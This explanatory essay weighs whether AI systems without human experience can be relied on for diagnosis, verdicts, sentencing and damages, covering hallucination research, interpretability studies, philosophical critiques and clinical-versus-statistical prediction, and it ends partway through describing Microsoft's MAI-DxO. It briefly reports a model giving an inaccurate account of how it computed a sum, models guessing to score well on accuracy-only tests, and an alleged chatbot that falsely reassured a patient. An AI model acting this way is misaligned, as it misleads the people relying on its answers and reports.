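# Can AI Without Human Experience Be Trusted in Diagnosis, Verdicts, Sentencing and Damages?

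## How AI systems reach a judgement, and what it means to trust one

Large language models are computer systems that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Doctors and lawyers now ask them professional questions, and two invented requests illustrate the range.

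A doctor tells an AI model about a patient who is thirty weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain under the right ribs, and asks what explains the symptoms. A lawyer tells it about a client who lost a leg in a road accident and asks what the loss is worth. The model uses the same process to answer both, and each gets a few confident paragraphs within seconds. Further tests can show whether the doctor was given the right answer. Past jury awards give the lawyer a range of sums, but no fact makes any one of them correct.

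### From training text to an answer

A language model is a network of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these connections in pretraining, by running billions or trillions of examples through the network. When the network predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections so that the next prediction is slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns whatever helps it predict the next piece of a document, which for a medical textbook includes a good deal of medicine. Nobody writes in the rules of obstetrics or personal injury law.

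The result, a base model, does little more than continue text. Post-training turns it into something that answers questions. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then have it produce answers, grade them, and adjust its connections to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some grades come from people, who mark the replies they prefer. Others come from an automatic check, which works only where a right answer exists, as in mathematics or computer code. A developer could grade a diagnosis against the one that doctors eventually confirmed. No such answer exists for the leg, so a grade can only reflect what the raters, or the people who wrote the grading rules, thought a good reply looks like.

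When the doctor's request arrives, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text (a word or part of a word), selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Newer "reasoning" models first generate intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", which has improved their results on complex problems. Many products also search the web and add what they find to the text the model continues from.

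A language model can plan ahead even though it produces text piece by piece. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, activity linked to the rhyme word "rabbit" appeared before it began the second line. The same line of research also gives reason to be careful with models' explanations of their answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, one approximating the total and the other determining the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. A doctor can check whether the reasons a model gives for a diagnosis are good, but it is harder to know whether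 those reasons produced the diagnosis.

### Why false statements come out fluent

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in the material it was given. A model can produce one without malfunctioning, by selecting one piece of text after another as it normally does. Suppose the lawyer asks what a jury awarded in a trial that only one local newspaper covered, and the model has so far written "The jury awarded the plaintiff". The probabilities in this example are invented, and each sum of money counts as one piece to keep the example short.

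| Next piece | Probability | True? |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 0.20 | No |
| $2.5 million | 0.18 | No |
| $3 million | 0.15 | No |
| $850,000 | 0.12 | Yes |
| All other sums together | 0.35 | No |

A model that picks the next piece of text in proportion to these probabilities completes the sentence falsely 88 times in 100, and one that always picks the most likely piece does so every time. Either way, the sentence is grammatical, the sum is one a jury might award, and the next words ("for pain and suffering") follow as smoothly as they would after the true figure. The spread of the probabilities reflected the uncertainty; for "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability would go to "Paris". But the reader sees only the piece that was picked, not the probabilities.

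*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why the probabilities are so spread out and why the reply did not begin with "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

Their explanation of the spread compares two tasks, generating true statements and sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. For a pretrained model they prove that

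error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might produce, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from real frequencies. Both corrections are small for a fact like a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a pretrained model will generate false statements where no pattern separates them from true ones, as is the case for birthdays but not for spelling. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of pet photographs, from which an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs but no algorithm can learn to predict a pet's birthday.

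For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a pretrained model's rate of false statements should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A jury award that only one newspaper reported is also this kind of fact.

Post-training could in principle teach the model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores zero and a guess scores, on average, its chance of being right. In the invented example, the guess of $1.2 million would score 0.20 points on average. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose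 between versions of a model partly by these scores.

OpenAI reports results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

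They propose deducting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.75, an error loses three points, and the lawyer's $1.2 million guess has an expected score of 0.20 − (0.80 × 3) = −2.2, against zero for declining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested such scoring on four leading models of late 2025, all since superseded. As a double check, each model answered 4,326 questions twice and withheld its answer if the two versions disagreed. For GPT-5, this lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 under a rule that deducted one point per error. More worrying for high-stakes use, when the models had no double check and the instructions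 announced a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The mathematics of pretraining seems solid as far as its assumptions hold. It is less clear how much of the remaining problem comes from the grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not separate the two by experiment. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for the incentive. It reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

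Lindsey and colleagues found one way a model's trained habit of declining to answer can fail. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, activity that leads to "I cannot answer" was on by default, and activity linked to familiar names switched it off. The model declined when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model lacked the information to answer correctly. How often such failures happen in medical work has to be measured, and the rates vary with the task.

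### Risk scores and image classifiers

Courts and hospitals also use older kinds of automated judgement, which fail in other ways. One is the risk score, a number computed from facts about a defendant that estimates the chance of a new offence or a missed court date. For example, a formula might add two points for each missed court date and one point if the defendant is under 25. The same facts always give the same score, and anyone who has the formula can redo the calculation. The formula may be based on poor data or leave out what matters most about a person, but the calculation cannot introduce a conviction that wasn't in the input.

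An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "melanoma" or "harmless mole". Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, the first layers of an image-processing network may detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns. When a classifier makes a mistake, it typically chooses the wrong label. A language model, by contrast, is pretrained on text whose statements aren't labelled true or false, and it can produce any text, including a description of a court case that never took place. It can also give different answers to the same question.

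The line between specialised systems and general-purpose models has blurred somewhat, because general-purpose models now accept images and will describe a scan in prose. But a classifier's record on skin photographs is no evidence of what a chatbot will write about the same photographs, and a study of risk scores does not establish how well a language model would do at sentencing.

### Three senses of "understanding"

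People have disputed for years whether any of this amounts to understanding. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the argument over whether such systems understand language, and the situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. The question is difficult partly because people use "understanding" to mean at least three different things.

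One kind of understanding is the ability to do the task well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls this functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks. A model has functional understanding of obstetrics to the extent that it answers questions about pregnant patients well across varied cases and wordings, which tests measure directly.

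Another is grasping causes and meanings, such as seeing that the blood pressure, the headache and the pain belong together because one disease produces all of them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats understanding as a grasp of connections, often causal ones, and argues that varieties of it can be ascribed to language models based on their internal mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues supply a medical example close to the doctor's request above. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with those symptoms and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one further symptom to ask about. It answered "visual disturbances", a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The request never named pre-eclampsia, but activity linked to it arose inside the model, alongside activity for disorders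 of the bile system. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia activity, the model's likeliest answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a bile disorder. This is good evidence that the candidate diagnosis helped produce the answer, but it is a single textbook case, and the researchers say their method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the requests they try.

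Others deny that text can supply this kind of grasp. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. On this view, a language model completes patterns of words, has no access to the world those words refer to, and cannot represent truth.

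The remaining sense is lived experience, which is knowledge gained by undergoing something rather than by reading about it, such as pain under the ribs, fear for a child or the first months without a leg. *Six misconceptions about large language models* distinguishes "human-like, embodied, experiential understanding" from the functional kind and denies that language models have it. People can also have some of the three kinds of understanding without the others. A male obstetrician may treat pre-eclampsia expertly and know its causes without ever having had it, while a woman who nearly died of it may be unable to explain what happened in her body. Much of the disagreement about AI judgement is over which of the three a given decision requires.

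### Reliance, trust and ground truth

People use "trust" for two attitudes. Reliance is expecting a thing to perform well, as one relies on a thermometer. Trust in the stricter sense also involves expecting the trusted party to answer for what it does, which some philosophers hold no machine can do. Research on users mostly doesn't separate the two. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, Yarza Navarro-Schär defines trust in AI as being willing to depend on a system and bear the risk of its errors, in the belief that it is capable and means well. The belief that it means well goes beyond reliance, towards the stricter sense of trust. She calls trust "calibrated" when it matches the system's actual performance, so that people neither follow bad advice nor ignore good advice.

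Her example of too much trust is a Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and reinforced his decision to stay at home, and in July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). If the allegations are true, he relied on the chatbot and it performed badly. He had to turn to the company to hold someone accountable.

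To judge how much to rely on an AI system, people need a record of its right and wrong answers. That record requires a ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently. Diagnosis often has one, because a urine test, a biopsy or the later course of the illness can show whether the doctor's model was right. But some patients recover or die without anyone learning what they had.

A prison sentence has no such test. One can check years later whether the offender committed another crime, but that tests only a forecast, and a judge also weighs what the offender deserves, mercy and the example set to others. For damages for the leg, a lawyer can compare the model's figure with past awards or with what the jury decides. Those are other people's judgements of the same question, and they may differ widely or share a fault. The scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose would penalise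 a model for inventing a precedent in its reply to the lawyer, but it would not show whether $1.2 million is too little for a leg.

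## The view that sound judgement needs human experience

Whether $1.2 million is too little for a leg depends partly on what life without the leg is like. Critics of AI have argued since the 1970s that a machine cannot know such things, and that this makes its judgement unsound in medicine and law. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some judgements turn on what pain, fear or shame is like.
2. People learn what these are like by living through them.
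3. A language model has only descriptions of them.
4. So its answers keep the form of good judgement but fail in unusual cases, without any sign of failing.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that descriptions leave out something the judgement requires. Suppose a man tells a doctor that his chest pain is nothing and that he came only because his wife insisted. The doctor has been frightened herself and has played down her fear. A model has read many statements like his and what usually followed them. If he resembles the people in those texts, the model may do as well as the doctor. If he doesn't, she can still ask herself what would make her talk that way, while the model can rely only on the most similar cases it has read, though its reply will be no less fluent.

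### Weizenbaum, Dreyfus and Searle

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came to this view through a program he had written. ELIZA, described in his 1966 paper, imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me", kept the word between them and put a stock phrase in front, producing "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other verb the same way. Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation* (2023) that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. He was more shocked that a psychiatrist, Kenneth Colby, seriously proposed handing part of a therapist's work to such programs. In a passage that Fjeldsted quotes in the manual for a Danish version of ELIZA, Weizenbaum wrote that he had thought it essential for a helper to take part in the other person's experience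 of a problem and to understand it largely through empathy.

Weizenbaum extended the point to courts in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, took the book to claim that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and said he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. He argued that a computer's "socialization", the knowledge it acquires from its experience with the world, must differ from a person's, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours over a certain range of human affairs. In the book, he accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*).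 He concluded that computers ought not to be given such tasks, a moral conclusion that would stand even if the machine were accurate. The alienness, however, bears on reliability, because a judge that learned about people in a different way might agree with us for years and then disagree without warning.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how experience changes a skill. In their model, a beginner at chess follows rules, such as those about controlling the centre. With practice, the player starts to notice a weakness on the king's side, later sees at a glance what a position is about, and finally sees the right move without, they hold, using rules at all. The body matters in this account because perceiving is also a skill, an idea Hubert Dreyfus took from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of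 Embodiment*, he describes how people's bodily skills determine how things appear to them. A nurse who has lifted hundreds of patients might notice that one is about to fall before she could say why.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, applied this to neural networks, the basis of language models. Their older objection, that nobody can write down an expert's rules, does not apply to networks, because they learn from examples. But a network must still group new cases with old ones of the same type, and any set of examples fits many definitions of "type". Dreyfus and Dreyfus retell a legend about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of woods with tanks hidden in them. It failed on new photographs, and someone noticed that the original tank pictures had all been taken on a sunny day, so the network had learned to detect shadows. They argue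 that a network would need the structure of the human brain and human socialization to share our sense of what counts as similar. They add that two networks can agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones, which leaves little reason to trust either on a new case.

They were writing about networks that performed far below experts, and about training on tens of thousands of cases. Today's models learn from many more cases, so fewer situations are new to them. But more examples only narrow the range of definitions a network might have learned, without showing which one it learned.

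The Dreyfus account also implies limits to what experts gain from experience. As Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) restate it, experts "do what normally works" when things are proceeding normally. According to the 1992 paper, even skilled people go back to reasoning from a theory when they face something entirely novel, much as beginners do. Experience should therefore help most in cases that resemble earlier ones without quite matching them, and its advantage may disappear in the strangest cases.

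Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, asked instead whether running a program could ever amount to understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in a story and questions about it. In one example, a customer gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, and the question is whether he ate it. Searle follows the rules and passes out the symbols for "no". His answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands nothing of the story. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that a program alone is not enough for understanding.

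Some critics replied that the whole system understands, including the man, the rules and the paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not know what a single symbol meant. Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answered that the man inside would only receive more symbols, some of them from the camera. He therefore thinks that adding a body to a program would not by itself give it understanding, whereas Hubert Dreyfus thinks the body is a large part of what is missing.

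If Searle is right, a model handles descriptions without understanding what they describe. But his argument does not support the claim that the model will therefore make mistakes. In his Chinese room thought experiment, he stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a patient would be no worse off for getting a diagnosis from such a room.

### Empathy, truth and reasonable doubt

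The claim about mistakes needs an explanation of the point at which experience contributes to a decision. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy*, offers one for medicine. It defines empathy as representing another person's viewpoint and understanding how it feels to have that viewpoint. Following Immanuel Kant, it treats empathy as a source of information, because feeling for others draws people's attention to facts they would miss if guided only by a sense of duty.

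According to the paper, two stages of diagnosis need such information. In "abduction", a doctor decides which conditions could explain the symptoms and deserve serious consideration. In "prioritization", she decides which to investigate or treat first. Both require weighing how likely a condition is against how harmful a mistake would be, which is why a doctor may test first for an improbable disease. The paper argues that a program without feelings may get the probabilities right but cannot judge how bad the harm would be for a particular patient.

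One of the paper's examples is chemotherapy for advanced cancer. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose treatment carries a 60% chance of death within two weeks, a 30% chance of six more months and a 10% chance of ten more years, while without treatment the patient will live about six months. Average survival with chemotherapy is about 14 months, so a program that maximised it would recommend treatment. A patient whose daughter is getting married in three months might well refuse. The paper argues that a program is unlikely to notice that it should ask what the patient values, or to interpret the answer properly. Doctors can draw on their own fears and hopes. The paper quotes the philosopher Samuel Gorovitz's observation that doctors who fall ill rarely learn new medical facts but do learn what it feels like to be a patient.

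The paper's evidence about machines is thin. It cites an experimental algorithm from 2022 that gave advice on clinical ethics from 20 inputs, and which critics doubted would work outside its training setting. It also cites a program for detecting diabetic eye disease, which the US regulator cleared only for people already diagnosed with diabetes and only with review by a physician. The paper treats these limits as a lasting result of missing empathy, but they could equally exist because the makers designed the program to find one disease. A general-purpose language model can ask a patient what she hopes for, which neither of these systems can do. The paper concedes that narrow predictive accuracy may not need empathy, and that it has not proved empathy to be the only way to get this information.

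Empathy can also distort judgement. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that people are "grotesquely partial to the near and dear", and the psychologist Paul Bloom prefers compassion, which he describes as concern for others without sharing their suffering. The paper argues that compassion without empathy may misjudge what would help, and that the empathy Kant recommends takes effort and corrects for bias. Kant thought people had a duty to seek out sickrooms and debtors' prisons. This is a good answer about what empathy should be, but it doesn't establish how often busy doctors and judges achieve it.

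In an essay for Scientific American, Walter Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has only read patient reports, and argues that language models differ from people in how they relate to truth. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's, but he reports that the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, while people referred to facts, past events and their own experience. He warns that readers may mistake fluent text for knowledge, a danger he calls "epistemia". He also argues that a model cannot detect its own hallucinations.

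The justifications are weak evidence of how the models reached their ratings. Anthropic found that Claude described a method of addition it had not used, and a model's account of how it judged a newspaper could be just as inaccurate. The claim about hallucination also seems too strong. Kalai and colleagues tried a double check on GPT-5 that caught many of its errors, so some errors can be detected, even if a reader can't detect them from any single answer.

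The philosopher Matthew Kotzen raised a related doubt about verdicts, on a panel that followed a mock trial with AI jurors in North Carolina. According to UNC School of Law, he argued that a system must represent the world before it can apply a standard such as reasonable doubt, and he was far from sure that language models do. This might matter because a juror has to imagine other ways the events could have happened and decide which are realistic. A system that had only learned which doubts lawyers tend to raise could mistake a common doubt for a reasonable one. Kotzen called the question of whether models believe or understand anything "dramatically unsettled", so his doubt is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that they fail. It also has more to do with grasping causes and meanings than with lived experience. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the same panel, spoke directly about experience,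 saying that jurors bring to their deliberations a knowledge of life that AI cannot replicate.

### Two cases from a hospital

In *Paging Dr. Bot*, the anaesthesiologist Ronald W. Dworkin (not the legal philosopher) gives an example of what this knowledge can do (Dworkin, 2023). He recalls examining an elderly Lebanese woman for a possible stroke in the 1980s. She could not name the current or previous American president, which on a standard test suggests that something is wrong. She told him that American politics didn't interest her, but that she knew all the kings of France and their mistresses. He judged that her mind was sound. He believes an AI would have diagnosed an impairment, because even a thousand descriptions of a normal mind cannot supply an intuition of one. But he didn't test this on an AI, and the patient explained herself in words, which a model could have read.

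Dworkin's other example, in *Dr AI will see you now* (2025), involves something nobody said. An operation had ended with a suture needle missing, and the patient urgently needed a breathing tube taken out. A few days earlier, Dworkin had seen the surgeon kissing a nurse. A different nurse, whom the surgeon had been dating, was assisting at the operation, and Dworkin remembered how violently she had torn open a bag of sutures. He guessed that a packet had flown out, estimated how far it might have gone, and found it in a basin of blood and saline.

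Dworkin's story combines two advantages. He knew what jealousy can do to a person's hands, and he also happened to have seen the kiss and heard the bag tear. A colleague who understood jealousy but didn't know about the kiss might have gone on searching the floor. The case is therefore better evidence that it helps to be in the room than that it helps to have been jealous. Dworkin expects Charlotte Blease, who argues in her book *Dr Bot* that AI should replace doctors in primary care, to dismiss the story as "anecdata", her word for a personal story offered in place of a general finding. She would have a point, because doctors are less likely to write essays about the times their intuition was wrong.

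### A strong claim and a weak one

The argument from experience can support two conclusions. The stronger is that an AI without human experience cannot be reliable. Dworkin holds something like this about medicine, because he thinks AI will always lack the intuition doctors rely on. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* comes close to it for general diagnosis and treatment advice, but makes an exception for narrow tasks. The weaker conclusion is that we cannot foresee where an AI without human experience will fail. Dreyfus and Dreyfus supply the basis for this claim, which also fits Weizenbaum's picture of an alien intelligence that is sometimes correct.

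Testing could refute the strong claim, that reliability requires experience, by showing that a model does as well as good doctors over a wide range of cases, including unusual ones. A high average score would not refute the weak claim. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and a doctor has time to check 100 of them. She might catch 40 of the 50 errors if she can tell which cases are risky, but only about five if she can't and has to check at random.

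The weak claim is too sweeping, though. People foresee a colleague's mistakes partly by imagining themselves in her place, at the end of a night shift or fond of a particular patient, and they can't do this with a model. But engineers learn where a bridge or an engine will fail by testing it, without sharing any experience with it. A more defensible version is that, without shared experience, people have to discover a system's weak points through testing and use, and may find some of them only after someone has been harmed.

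### Judging what one has never undergone

Judges sentence people to prison without having been there, and oncologists recommend chemotherapy without having had it. If they judge well, then sound judgement cannot require having undergone the thing being decided, and the strong claim that it does looks false without any test of AI.

Defenders of the view reply that the judge, like the defendant, has a human body and a social life. She has been shut in, ashamed, bored and parted from people she loves, and can draw on those experiences to imagine prison. *The Role of Empathy in Critical Reasoning* says that doctors need only some common ground with a patient's experience, and cites the philosopher Joel Smith, who holds that it is enough to have been in a state that matches the other person's to some degree. Weizenbaum and the Dreyfus brothers rely on the same idea when they write about socialization.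 On this argument, a language model has no common ground to start from.

The reply saves the strong claim from the simplest form of the objection, but anyone defending the claim must then hold that a small core of experience makes all the rest intelligible. A few bad nights are very different from ten years in a cell, so most of what a judge knows about prison must come from testimony, reports and imagination, and a model has read far more testimony than she has. Dworkin offers an analogy: someone who has read descriptions of a town but never been there may think he knows a lot about it when he doesn't. The analogy is appealing, but none of these writers shows by experiment that the core is indispensable. A doctor born unable to feel pain would be a closer comparison to a model than the judge is, though even that doctor would know fear and grief.

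The reply also implies that human judgement gets worse the less the two people have in common. The psychologist Martin Hoffman, whom the empathy paper cites, says people empathise more readily with those who resemble them. A judge who has little in common with a defendant may therefore be less reliable than the reply suggests.

The weak claim withstands the objection better. Lawyers and appeal courts have a fair idea of how human judges go wrong, including judges who have never been imprisoned, but they have no such familiarity with language models.

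### What the view predicts

If sound judgement needs human experience, a model should make more of its errors in cases that are atypical or where important cues are unspoken. People also do worse on atypical cases, so a test must compare the model with experienced people and check whether the gap between them widens in these cases. It must also distinguish missing information from missing understanding. If a doctor reading the same transcript overlooks the same thing as the model, the transcript probably lacks the necessary information.

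Written cases may also understate what people can do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that people cope well in everyday situations, such as conversations, but when they read a description of one, their accounts of what they would do are unreliable and vary with the wording. If the same is true of consultations, a model could outperform doctors on written cases and still do worse with patients.

The view also predicts that a model's confidence will not track its accuracy. Researchers can check this by grouping answers by the model's stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right. If nine in ten of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct, and half of those given with 50% confidence, the prediction is wrong. The results on factual questions described earlier are mixed, and such questions don't depend on knowing what fear or shame is like. A fairer test would record a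 model's confidence that the man with chest pain is hiding how bad it feels, then check whether he was.

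## The view that tested performance is what counts

Checking whether the man with chest pain was hiding how bad it felt would test the argument from experience. Supporters of a rival view think such a check is all anyone needs. They would compare how often doctors and a model are right about patients like him, and rely on whichever is right more often. Whether the model has ever been afraid matters to them only if it affects how often the model is right.

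Supporters also argue that AI should be compared with whoever is on duty when a patient or defendant needs a decision, not with the excellent doctor critics often have in mind. The person on duty may be tired, may have forgotten a disease last met in medical school, and may disagree with a colleague. A machine that errs in one case in ten would be a good replacement for people who err in one in three, but not for people who err in one in twenty.

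### Formulas against clinicians

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, who also practised psychotherapy, made this comparison in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person forms an opinion from the information, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule turns the same kind of information into a forecast, for example by adding up points. Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared the two, depending on how strict the criteria for including them were. The outcomes predicted included success in training, reoffending on parole and recovery from mental illness. In all but one study, the rule did about as well as the people or better.

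The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes one of these studies in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Counsellors predicted first-year students' grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. They also had each student's school grades, several aptitude test results and a personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

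Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate than people. The rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The results varied little with the type of task or the experience of the people judging. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting a person is what makes human judgement better.

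The rules succeed partly because they are consistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, so that it copied the weight the clinician usually gave to each part of the test. The formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they copied. They used only the clinicians' own knowledge but applied it in the same way every time.

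This research supports the method of comparing track records and weakens the claim that experience reliably improves forecasts. It offers much less support for language models. Meehl's rules were derived from known outcomes in similar cases and, like risk scores, could not invent facts or give different answers to the same case. A language model can do both, so its performance has to be tested separately.

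### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known example of when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, based on his habits, but an observer learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data. The observer should ignore the formula and predict that the professor will stay at home.

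A formula plus a sensible person does not always beat the formula alone. Consider an invented example in which 900 of 1,000 professors with the same habits go to the cinema. The formula predicts that all of them will go, so it is right 900 times. An observer who overrules it only for the ten with broken legs is right 910 times.

Now suppose she also overrules the formula for 90 professors who looked tired or mentioned a deadline. She has good reason to, since 30% of them stay at home, three times the usual rate. But she corrects 27 predictions and makes 63 correct ones wrong, so her total of correct predictions falls to 874, below the formula's. Overruling the formula improves accuracy only when a new fact, such as a broken leg, makes the formula more likely to be wrong than right, so a more accurate formula takes stronger evidence to overrule.

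*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study of patients with possible progressive brain disease. A rule based on test scores classified 83% of new cases correctly. With the same data, inexperienced clinicians classified 63% correctly and experienced ones 58%. When the researchers showed them the rule's answer, the inexperienced clinicians improved to 68% and the experienced ones to 75%. Both groups would have done better by accepting the rule's answer every time.

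A language model changes the problem somewhat. Someone can simply mention the cast in the request, and a model that has read about broken legs can take it into account, as a points formula cannot. But a model that weighs every detail can also give too much weight to a tired look. It therefore avoids one weakness of formulas and may share one of the observer's. (Whether doctors improve when they work together with AI is a separate question, taken up under human review.)

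### How good are the people?

Plenty of evidence shows that professionals are inconsistent. Kahneman reports that experienced radiologists who twice judged the same chest X-ray as normal or abnormal contradicted themselves 20% of the time. *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder et al., 2014) found that doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections as a clinic session went on, with odds about a quarter higher in the fourth hour than in the first.

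Judges differ in their sentencing too. In a 1974 study for the US Federal Judicial Center, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge sent the same case files to 50 federal judges and asked each what sentence they would give. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

A more famous result about tired judges is less certain. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65% again after a food break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in a session. The order of cases may explain much of the drop.

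These findings lower the standard a machine has to meet, but they don't show that any machine meets it. To show that, researchers have to test people and machines on the same cases.

### MAI-DxO and its five simulated doctors

The strongest recent result of this kind in medicine comes from Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The program has one language model play a panel of five doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint, described the design.

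Their test uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these cases because they are hard and instructive. Earlier tests usually gave the model the whole case at once. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, objects to this in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

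In Microsoft's test, the participant, a person or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, has not improved with antibiotics. The participant can then ask questions, order tests, or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the full case file and releases only the findings that the participant requests. It does not answer vague requests such as "blood work".

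The published cases don't contain the result of every test a participant might order. At first the Gatekeeper returned "Not Available" for missing results, but this showed participants which lines of inquiry were unproductive. The researchers then had it make up realistic results that fit the rest of the case. Doctors reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, none of which revealed the diagnosis.

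Another model grades the final diagnosis from one to five against the published answer. A four or five counts as correct, meaning treatment would stay largely the same. Microsoft's own doctors graded 112 diagnoses as a check and disagreed with the model about whether five of them were correct. They thought the model's grade was too strict in four of those five.

MAI-DxO itself works in rounds. The five roles are:

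- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best separate the leading candidates.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the favourite and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be equally informative, and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
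- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

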